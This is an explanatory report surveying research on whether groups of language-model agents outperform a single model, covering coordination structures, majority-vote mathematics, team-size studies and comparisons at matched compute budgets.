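# Do groups of language-model agents outperform a single model? The evidence

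## What is a multi-agent language-model system?

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves or attempt it in parallel. Each agent runs on a language model and keeps its own record of the work. In one common design, an agent plans a piece of research and assigns the parts to others. In another, several agents answer the same question and then read each other's answers. Developers build these systems hoping the group will do better than a single model. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether it does, partly because they use the same words for different things.

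### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cost of a run is usually measured in tokens. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents it has been given. A bigger window helps less than one might expect. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) cites earlier findings that attention is spread more thinly over long inputs and that models often favour evidence near the start or end of the context over evidence in the middle.

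By itself, a language model only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in software that treats certain outputs as commands, such as "search the web for this" or "run this code", carries them out and adds the results to the model's context. This is called tool use, and a model that keeps using tools until a task is finished is called an agent. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

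Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop down formally. The agent holds a history, *h*, which at first contains only the task. Each turn then has three steps:

- The model reads *h*, reasons in text and chooses an action: *action = π(h)*, where *π* is the agent's decision rule, here the language model itself.
- The environment (a search engine, a file system, a website) returns an observation: *observation = E(action)*.
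- The software appends both to the record: *new h = h + (action, observation)*.

An agent that has to find a company's debt might search for its annual reports, get a list of five files, open the newest, read it, and so on. The history grows with every turn, and once it outgrows the context window, the software has to cut something out.

### One agent or several

A single-agent system is one such loop with one continuous record, however many tools it uses. It remains a single agent if the model criticises its own draft and tries again, a technique called self-reflection. Kim and colleagues exclude self-reflection from multi-agent work because it all happens in one context. When the model criticises its draft, it still has the full record of how it wrote it, including wrong turns, so no information has to be passed on. Self-reflection therefore lacks the main benefit a second agent could offer,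 which is a reader who has not seen the reasoning. It also avoids the main handicap of a group, which is that messages between agents leave out information.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents, each with its own context, and combines their outputs or passes them between agents. The agents may all be copies of the same model. *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic's guide for developers, distinguishes these systems by their use of separate conversation contexts coordinated by code. By this standard, a model that plays planner and then reviewer within one conversation is still one agent.

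Researchers disagree about whether agents that never communicate form a multi-agent system. Kim and colleagues say they do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, classes a method as single-agent unless at least one model call reads what another line of work has produced. Five separate attempts at a problem, with the answer chosen by vote, are therefore a multi-agent system under the first definition but a single model sampled five times under the second. This report uses the first definition, which is broader and more common, but under it a gain from "more agents" may involve no cooperation.

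### Four ways to connect the agents

A system's coordination structure is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues distinguish four structures, and a small task shows how they differ. Suppose a user wants a report on the revenue, debt and legal disputes of three companies, A, B and C. A is suing B, but only A's filings mention the lawsuit.

A single agent reads about A, then B, then C, and then writes. When it starts on B, its history already contains the lawsuit. By the time it gets to C, its history also contains many pages about A and B that it no longer needs.

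**Independent.** Three agents take one company each and exchange no messages, and a last step joins their texts. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, that step only places the outputs together, with no comparison and no vote. The work goes quickly, but the lawsuit appears under A and is missing under B, and if one agent reports in euros and another in dollars, nothing in the system catches it. (In another common form of the independent structure, every agent writes the whole report and the user or a program picks one.)

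In a **centralized** system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task, starts a subagent for each company, reads their results and assembles the report. Subagents exchange messages only with the orchestrator. The lawsuit reaches the section on B only if A's subagent includes it in its summary and the orchestrator recognises that it bears on B and passes it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same weakness in code review, where a subagent checking security finds a login flaw that affects another subagent's analysis of the program's architecture. The orchestrator becomes a bottleneck, and important details are often lost after several handoffs.

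In a **decentralized** system, no agent is in charge. Each agent drafts its part, then reads the others' drafts and revises over several rounds, until they all agree or reach the round limit. B's agent now learns of the lawsuit directly, in the second round. The drawback is the amount of reading. If every agent is connected to every other, three agents have six one-way channels and ten have ninety. Some systems replace the messages with a shared document or database that all the agents read and write.

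In a **hybrid** system, an orchestrator keeps the plan, but some subagents can also contact each other. A's subagent tells B's subagent about the lawsuit, so the two sections are already consistent when the orchestrator gets them.

Kim and colleagues also give formulas for the approximate number of model calls each structure needs. The table applies them to the example, assuming that each company takes ten steps to research and that groups working in rounds complete two rounds, repeating all ten steps in each.

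| Structure | Who exchanges messages | Approximate model calls | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | steps | 30, one after another |
| Independent | each agent to the final step only | agents × steps, plus 1 | 31, mostly in parallel |
| Centralized | orchestrator with each subagent | rounds × agents × steps, plus 1 per round | 62 |
| Decentralized | every agent with every other | rounds × agents × steps, plus 1 | 61 |
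| Hybrid | orchestrator with each subagent, plus some subagents with each other | as centralized, plus the peer rounds | 63, with one peer round |

A second round is often shorter than the first, so the totals for the last three rows are somewhat too high. Nearly all of the increase in calls here comes from the repeated rounds, since splitting the task adds almost none.

### Why a group might do better

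The simplest reason to use a group is that its agents can work in parallel. Kim and colleagues describe a single agent working on a financial question that searched the news, then company filings, and then explored for five more turns without covering enough ground. A group under an orchestrator could pursue several kinds of evidence at once. It is less clear that this saves time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expected large savings in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). But according to Anthropic's guide, groups often take longer than one agent would because they do so much more computation in total, and their main benefit is thoroughness.

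A second agent also starts with an empty context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, uses the term "context pollution" for useful information buried under logs and notes, and "context rot" for the decline in performance as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. A subagent can read through this material and return a summary. In Anthropic's example, a customer-support agent needs one fact from an order history of more than 2,000 tokens, so a subagent reads the history and passes on the 50 to 100 relevant tokens.

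A related argument for using several agents is that each can specialize. An agent that works with customer records, marketing software and a messaging service may have more than 40 tools to choose from, and Anthropic reports that such agents often confuse similar operations. Choosing is easier if the tools are split among three agents with about a dozen each. A single agent's instructions can also conflict, for example if it must be patient with customers but strict when reviewing code.

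These last two arguments have weakened as single agents have improved. Anthropic notes that a single agent can now compress its history as it works and look up tool definitions when it needs them instead of loading them all at the start, which cuts token use by up to 85%.

Independent checking may work better, because a tester needs to know only what a program should do, not why it looks the way it does, so little is lost in the handoff. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, recommends a fresh subagent for reviews because it does not inherit the assumptions of the main conversation. But two copies of one model share the same training and may well overlook the same mistake. A checker may also approve the work after running just one or two tests and seeing them pass, which Anthropic considers the most significant failure.

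Finally, several agents can try different approaches. Epoch AI argues that this helps on hard problems because nobody can predict all the steps of a solution in advance. The benefit depends on whether the attempts really differ and whether the system can recognise the good one.

### Why a group might do worse

A single agent has its whole history available at every step. A group has to compress that history into messages, and the sender must decide what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter. A message could easily omit the lawsuit between A and B, for example. Kim and colleagues call this basic problem a "coordination tax". Anthropic compares it to the game of telephone, and reports an experiment in which a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

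Agents that cannot see each other's progress also duplicate work or make incompatible changes. OpenAI therefore suggests using parallel agents for jobs that are mostly reading, and being more cautious when several agents edit code at once. A shared document reduces duplication but introduces a problem Anthropic calls a reactive loop, in which one agent posts a finding, another responds, the first responds to that, and the exchange uses up tokens without making progress.

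Errors can also spread. If A's subagent misreads thousands as millions, the orchestrator will rank the companies by a false figure, and it can't catch the mistake because it sees only the summary, not the original page. When several agents answer the same self-contained question, a vote can override one wrong answer. But Kim and colleagues argue that in long tasks mistakes accumulate instead of cancelling out, because later steps build on earlier ones.

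Groups of agents also cost more to run. In Anthropic's tests, they typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because each agent needs its own copy of the background and because messages and summaries also use tokens.

None of these arguments settles the question in general. Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and measured effects ranging from an 81% relative improvement over a single agent to a 70% decline, depending on the task and how the agents were organized.

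### Better than what?

The question is now practical because the leading laboratories sell multi-agent systems as ordinary product features. In March 2026, Willison (2026) described the subagent pattern as widely supported in coding agents. Claude Code starts subagents without being asked, in a centralized structure, and offers a heavier "agent teams" mode for work in which the agents need to communicate. In earlier documentation, OpenAI told users that Codex would start subagents only on request. In a more recent version, it describes a setting called Ultra that lets ChatGPT delegate without being asked when parallel agents would noticeably improve speed or quality. In October 2026, the company also began letting some subscribers send one request to several GPT-6 Pro agents at once (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*), which is closer to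 the independent structure.

"Better than a single model" is ambiguous, and often means better than one quick reply. But five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten model calls, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, and ten calls might beat one even if the agents never communicate. A stricter comparison asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, a method called majority voting. Longer tasks may have no short answer to vote on, so the usual strict test is a matched budget, where the single agent gets the same budget as the group. Researchers must still choose what to match, since a group that finishes in half the time may have used five times the tokens.

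## How far does accuracy rise as more agents are added?

The simplest group is a majority vote among copies of one model that answer separately.

### What a vote can do

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each copy of a model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among five copies is right if at least three are right. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, the chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and the chance of all five is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, which add up to 68%. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, so voting lowers accuracy. A larger group is more likely to choose whichever answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

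When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other. A vote among answers from a model that is right 30% of the time can therefore still pick the right answer, if no single wrong answer is as common.

Real tests mix questions of both kinds. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical test in which 60% of the questions are easy (each copy is right 85% of the time) and 40% are hard (each copy is right 40% of the time).

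| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 71% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 61% |

On the mixed test, five voters do better than either one or 25. The group soon gets nearly all the easy questions right. After that, extra voters only make it more consistently wrong on the hard ones, so its score falls towards 60%, the share of easy questions.

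Shared mistakes limit the gain in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that a group of *K* agents is worth:

*effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The formula describes how well averaging removes random variation. It does not directly give the accuracy of a vote, but it shows how quickly the benefit of adding agents shrinks. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a thousand are still equivalent to slightly less than two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3. Making the agents less alike can therefore help far more than adding new ones, which is one argument for mixing different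 models.

Copies of one model can have correlated errors even if their answers to each question are independent random draws, because all the copies are more likely to get the same questions wrong. In the mixed test above, this alone produces a correlation of about 0.22 across the whole test.

Stronger models have not removed the problem. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system organized in phases solved 78%. They say a simple system settles into an "idea basin", one line of reasoning that it never leaves. Their phased system explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. With only 23 problems, each one changes the score by more than four percentage points, but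 the gap between 35% and 78% is about ten problems.

Communication can also make agents more alike. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which randomly paired agents each chose a word and earned a reward if they matched. The larger the population, the more predictable the word it settled on, which was sometimes one that its members individually disfavoured. Depending on the model and the pair of words, the number of agents needed to make the outcome effectively certain ranged from two to around ten thousand. There was no correct word, so the experiments do not measure accuracy, but they show that a large group can agree almost perfectly for reasons unrelated to evidence.

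### The agent-count studies of 2024

Three studies from 2024 shaped the discussion of how many agents to use. They tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but some of the patterns they found have held up.

In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied majority voting to up to 40 answers per question. Their "agents" were mostly single model calls without tools. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so for coding tasks the researchers chose the program whose text overlapped most with the others. They tested GPT-3.5 and the open model Llama 2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

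Accuracy rose for every model on all five benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller Llama model rose from 35% to 59%, while the larger one scored 54% with a single answer. The smaller model needed about 15 copies to match that score, which takes very roughly three times as much computation as one answer from the larger model. The gains varied, and on a chess task they were only one to four points. GPT-3.5 reached 85% on GSM8K with 40 votes, still below the 88% that GPT-4 scored with one answer.

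Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, raised the number of calls to 1,000 and found that more voters could lower the score. They tested GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice tests. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy first rose and then fell. They explained this by separating easy questions from hard ones. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so more votes helped. On one hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost certainly choose the wrong verdict.

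For a two-answer test with easy and hard questions, Chen and colleagues also derived the number of voters at which accuracy peaks:

*K\* = 2 × ln[ (α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]*

In this formula, *α* is the share of easy questions, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the chances that one call answers an easy question and a hard question correctly. The formula gives 5.2 for the mixed test in the table, close to the peak at five voters. Developers can estimate the curve for a real test from a small number of questions. Predicting which questions are hard is more difficult, and Chen and colleagues left that problem open.

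They also tried a filter, in which the model discarded answers it judged wrong before the vote. Even with the filter, accuracy did not always rise as agents were added. On a set of high-school physics questions, it fell first and then rose.

Later work has supported both studies, on different tasks. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) applied Li and colleagues' method to mathematics with up to 25 agents and again found gains, though voting did not close the gap in robustness to adversarial inputs. Voting has worked less consistently in long tasks. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested voting on each action taken by an agent that works on websites. On the benchmark WebArena-Lite, ten samples per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, but 20 samples did 0.2 points worse than ten. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell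 from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with 20. The likely reason is that samples proposing the same action in different words split the vote.

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied agents that build on each other's work. In their networks, each node is a worker that produces a draft, and each link between two workers has its own critic, which tells the next worker what to improve. Only the latest draft moves along the network, because the full conversations would soon overflow the context window. Qian and colleagues increased the number of workers from 1 to 64 and measured average quality on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming, software projects and writing. Quality grew slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, and they fitted it with a logistic curve, an S-shape that has a ceiling:

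*quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ*

Here *n* is the number of workers, and the four Greek letters are constants fitted separately for each network shape.

The paper's figure of "over a thousand agents" includes critics as well as workers. If 64 workers are all linked to one another, there are 2,016 links, each with its own critic. Most networks stopped improving at around a hundred agents, including critics, and Qian and colleagues considered 16 workers a reasonable choice. They also tested majority voting with the same number of model calls. It improved performance by only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents, which suggests that revising drafts added something that repeated answering did not.

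In the main comparison, which used about four workers, the best network had an average quality of 0.65, against 0.58 for a single model reasoning step by step. But on the programming benchmark, HumanEval, the single model scored 61% and the best of the six network shapes scored 55%. As the number of workers rose from 1 to 16, outputs became about 7.5 times longer, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs do better on some of their measures.

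*AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark, found the opposite trend in large networks. It gives agents a joint problem, such as agreeing on a leader, which they have to solve by passing messages. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily as the networks grew from 20 to 100 agents, reaching almost zero at 100. The two results are compatible. Qian and colleagues added workers to a task of fixed size, and a draft can improve even if some workers contribute nothing. In *AgentsNet*, the problem grows with the network, because every additional agent has to coordinate with the rest.

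### When a team divides the work

A voting group repeats the whole task, while a team can split it up. Extra agents then mainly offer speed, and the part of the task that cannot be split sets a limit. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967:

*speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *s* is the number of processors, or here, agents.

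Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to write a report on several companies. It spends 80 minutes reading filings, which a team could divide among its members, and 20 minutes planning and writing, which one agent has to do alone. Four agents finish in 20 + 80/4 = 40 minutes, 2.5 times as fast. Eight agents need 30 minutes and 16 need 25. The planning and writing take 20 minutes however large the team is, so the speedup never exceeds five, even if the agents coordinate perfectly and lose no time doing so.

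Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether this limit holds for language models. They reasoned that results about computer networks should carry over to teams of agents because, in both, each member sees only its own local information, members work at the same time and coordinate by sending messages, and any member can fail. They predicted that the parallel share of a task would cap a team's speedup. They also predicted that members of self-organizing teams would send more messages and get in each other's way more often, while teams with fixed assignments would suffer more from slow members. The work was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, but the figures that follow come from the March 2026 preprint.

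The experiments used teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write 20 small functions for a mathematics library, a data analysis or a graphics program. In the most parallel version, 18 of the functions were independent. The mixed version had a chain of 10 functions in which each built on the one before, and the most serial version had a chain of 16. Under Amdahl's law, a team of five can be at most about 3.6 times as fast as a single agent on the most parallel version, 1.7 times on the mixed version and 1.2 times on the most serial version.

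When a program assigned the functions in advance, the teams' gains followed the predicted order, with the largest on the parallel tasks and almost none on the serial ones. But even on the parallel tasks, the typical speedup across team sizes was 2.19, significantly below the limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude's results alone were not significantly below the limit.

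Teams that chose their own tasks did much worse than teams with assigned tasks. Their median speedup was 0.88, against 1.36, so they were usually slower than one agent. They overwrote each other's files and had a median of 19 failed tests per run, against 4. In one run, three agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to three decimal places while another planned to use two. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of these were from idle agents reporting that they were idle or congratulating the agent still working.

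As predicted, the one advantage of self-organization was that faster agents could take over unfinished work. This reduced the median wait for the slowest member to 1.42 seconds per round, from 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments, but the saving was too small to make up for the conflicts.

On the serial tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, but finished only 1.13 times as fast. Self-organizing teams used more tokens each time they grew, but did not get faster.

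These experiments probably make teams look somewhat better than they would in practice. Mieczkowski and colleagues specified in advance which functions depended on which, and a simple program assigned the functions. A real orchestrator has to use tokens to work out the dependencies and can get them wrong. The researchers also repeated runs that timed out and left them out of the analysis if they kept failing, and this happened only in self-organizing teams. Agents declared functions finished without a separate check, so the main results concern time and cost more than the quality of the code.

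### Where team size peaks, and by what measure

Other 2026 studies report a best team size, but the number depends on what they measured. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents, all running the model Kimi K2, build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. They report an optimum of about eight agents based on tokens per agent, which does not measure whether the applications worked or how long they took to build.

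A team that uses few tokens per agent can also use more in total than a single agent. Suppose a project needs 64 units of tokens regardless of team size, 10 more for each agent, and, for coordination, the square of the number of agents. One agent uses 75 units. Eight agents use 26 each, the lowest figure for any team size, but 208 in total. In Wu and colleagues' experiments too, total token use kept rising with the number of agents, so the "optimal" team of eight used more than a single agent did. The result indicates where the added coordination starts to outweigh the benefit of sharing the fixed token use, but it gives no reason to prefer eight agents to one.

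In *MonoScale*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of specialized agents to which an orchestrator, called the router, could assign work. This is different from the number working on a question at once. They measured task success on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the router, the score fell from 0.558 with five specialists to 0.491 with ten. With a smaller Qwen3 model, it peaked at 0.461 with seven and dropped to 0.424 with ten.

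Shao and colleagues attribute the decline to the router, which has only a description of each new agent and may send precise work to an unreliable one. They had the system generate practice tasks for each new specialist, record its successes and failures, and summarize the results in notes for the router. If the notes did not help, the router could go back to using only the earlier specialists. With this preparation, the Qwen3 system kept improving as the pool grew, so the earlier peak at seven agents seems to have resulted more from the router's lack of information than from any fixed limit on the number of agents.

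## Does the advantage survive when a single model gets the same budget?

A group can beat a single model because its agents coordinate well, or simply because it does more computing. In *PACE* (November 2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two effects with an identity:

*group − single = (group − best) + (best − single)*

Each term is an accuracy. "Single" is the model's accuracy when it gives one greedy answer, picking the most likely token at every step. "Best" is the highest accuracy the same model could reach on the group's budget without communication, by voting over many answers, thinking for longer or both. The gap between group and best is the effect of coordination, and the gap between best and single is the effect of extra computing.

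*PACE* gives a made-up example in which three agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. The question takes 400 tokens to read and an answer takes 100 to write, so the first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second round each agent also reads two answers, which uses 3 × 700 = 2,100 tokens and brings the total to 3,600. The group is right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a greedy pass and 72% for a vote among separate answers that uses the same 3,600 tokens. Extra computing therefore added 12 points and coordination took away two. Comparing the group with a vote among only three answers, one per agent, would hide this loss, because that vote uses less than half the tokens and scores 68%.

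The identity is true by definition, so it can't show what caused a gain. The "best" single-model result also can't be observed directly, since there may always be a better way for a single model to use the budget. A benefit from coordination is therefore easier to rule out than to establish. One baseline that matches the group without using more resources is enough to rule it out. To claim a gain, the group has to beat a baseline that used at least as many resources, and the gain is then shown only relative to that baseline.

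### Four kinds of baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts published comparisons into four categories:

| Baseline | What the single model gets | What it means if the group wins |
|---|---|---|
| A. Greedy pass | One answer | The group and its extra computing together beat one answer |
| B. Several samples | A vote among several answers, often one per agent | The group beats repeated answering, but may have used more tokens |
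| C. Matched resources | The same limit on a named resource | The group wins under that limit, though other costs may differ |
| D. Full cost curve | Many budgets, with accuracy recorded at each | The group beats the tested alternatives at about its own cost |

The budget could be measured in thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, or calls to tools and checkers. No comparison can equalize all six, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results.

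Giving the single model one answer per agent falls far short of matching tokens. The number of separate answers that cost as much as one debate is:

*k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r*

Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. In each of the last two rounds, every agent also reads four messages, for a total of 40. If *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the debate uses as many tokens as 15 + 40*r* single answers. In *PACE*'s debate experiment, a debate used 19,571 tokens and a single answer used 874, a ratio of 22.4, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.185. A five-answer vote would use less than a quarter of the debate's tokens. If the agents reread the whole history each round, as they do in some systems, the debate uses as many tokens as about 29 single answers.

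### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. On average, the groups scored 3.2 percentage points below a greedy pass and 4.2 points below a sampled or resource-matched baseline.

Groups lost even to a greedy pass, which is odd, but that result depends heavily on Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study of debate, which supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that study, the groups were only 0.5 points below a greedy pass, though still 2.9 points below the stronger baselines.

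The two averages also come from different sets of studies. Five studies compared the same groups with both a greedy pass and a sampled baseline, so they allow a cleaner test. Sampling raised the single model's score by 3.6 points on average. The group beat the greedy pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer led once the single model could use several samples. Only 15 of those 53 wins had been larger than chance could plausibly explain.

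The audit can't establish how often groups help in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the first five studies by hand and added four of seven further candidates. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, so the collection probably leans against groups. The pooled estimate corresponds to a group scoring about 45% where a single model scores 50%. But the 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from about 37% to 53%, which includes modest gains. Two more studies with gains at the top of that range would make the pooled deficit statistically uncertain.

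### Teams designed by software

One of the nine studies, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also recorded what each system cost. It tested six frameworks that design a team of agents automatically. In one, a model writes the code for a team, tries it on practice questions and revises it. In another, a trained orchestrator decides which agents to start. The baseline was a majority vote among five answers. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science, hard mathematics, software repair and web research.

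They report that the vote was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost when the frameworks' spending on design search is included. The reanalysis in *PACE* found a smaller difference in cost, with the median team costing 1.6 times as much as the vote. Teams were ahead in 27 of 107 comparisons. This count is somewhat unfair to the teams, because Jwalapuram and colleagues list the best of several scores for the single model. But when they examined how the teams worked, they found that agents with different titles often did the same work and that many teams amounted to asking one model the same question repeatedly, which may explain why the extra spending helped so little.

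The clear exception was the mathematics section of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made substantial gains. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model must be quite capable before it can benefit from a complicated team. That is plausible, but results from one benchmark are weak evidence for it.

The researchers also built a task that should suit a team. Each of its 588 questions gives 30 days of share prices and a list of trades by several investors, and asks which investor could have reached a certain profit or loss first (or last). Agents can work on each investor separately. With GPT-5, the automatic teams scored between 20.2% and 63.0% and cost from $427 to $9,239, while the five-answer vote scored 57.0%. A team the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% and cost $555.

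In the hand-designed team, agents looked up prices and did the calculations, while an ordinary Python program assigned the work and picked the winner. The single model had no such program, so the result shows that a well-engineered workflow can improve performance a great deal, but not how much of the gain came from using several agents.

### A positive result on a cost curve

Only one of the nine studies found that groups did better on average than a sampled or matched baseline. That study, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It compared voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents at many budgets. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer the question, a second set of copies reads all the answers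 and writes improved ones, and a final copy combines the results.

A single pass scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times the computing, a vote over ten answers reached 68.7%, a debate among four agents 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents with five copies and four layers 71.4%. Self-refinement did worse than a single pass. Voting levelled off at around ten answers, so a larger vote would probably not have caught up with debate or mixture-of-agents. Across all the methods, extra computing helped most on hard questions, raising accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%, and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones.

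Wunderlich and colleagues measured each method's budget as estimated processing time, including the time to move the model's weights from memory to the processor. This is more realistic than counting arithmetic operations, but they matched the budgets only approximately. The lead over voting is small for a test of this size, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. Debate and mixture-of-agents also have more settings to vary than voting does, which gives them more chances to get a high score by luck.

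Their result did not hold when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested mixture-of-agents on the same benchmark with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

### Equal limits on thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026), Tran and Kiela gave single models and groups the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Prompts and final answers didn't count toward the limit. The study used multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. To find out where the director of a film's sequel was born, for example, a model has to identify the sequel, then its director, then the director's birthplace.

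The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and the MuSiQue questions all needed four steps. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all working without tools. The single model got the whole budget for one call. Each group divided the budget among its workers, and a final agent produced the answer. There were five group designs:

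- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each consider the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticize each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

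The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking-token limit | Single model | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
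| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Most groups led at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upward, the single model had the highest average. Its lead over the best group was three points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 points at 10,000.

The near-tie at a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens still favours the single model, because the budget was a ceiling and the groups used much more of it. On FRAMES, a single Qwen3 agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3%, but the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble used 5,571.

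The averages combine very different results for different models. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, DeepSeek scored 41.7% alone, while its best group scored 36.0%. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000, debate scored 47.0% and the single model 41.9%, a gap too large to attribute to sampling error. Tran and Kiela describe the single model as best or statistically tied at every budget above the lowest. In this case, that is true only of a single-model variant that was prompted to compare several interpretations before answering and scored 45.5%.

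The Gemini results are also harder to interpret because Google's interface treats the thinking budget as a guide, not a strict limit. At a limit of 100 tokens on FRAMES, the sequential group built on Gemini 2.5 Pro used a reported 281 thinking tokens and the single model 84, which may explain much of the groups' lead at low budgets. The reported counts also don't match the visible reasoning. At a limit of 10,000 on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a reported 1,687 thinking tokens, but its visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens long, hardly more than at a limit of 1,000. The rest may be hidden reasoning, but outsiders can't check. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the budgets they requested, which doesn't guarantee that the groups and the single model used equal computation.

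The same study also compared a single agent with the sequential group without the limit, using several Gemini versions. With the newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the single agent scored 49.1% and the group scored 48.9%. Both systems improved with a stronger model, but the group gained no advantage.

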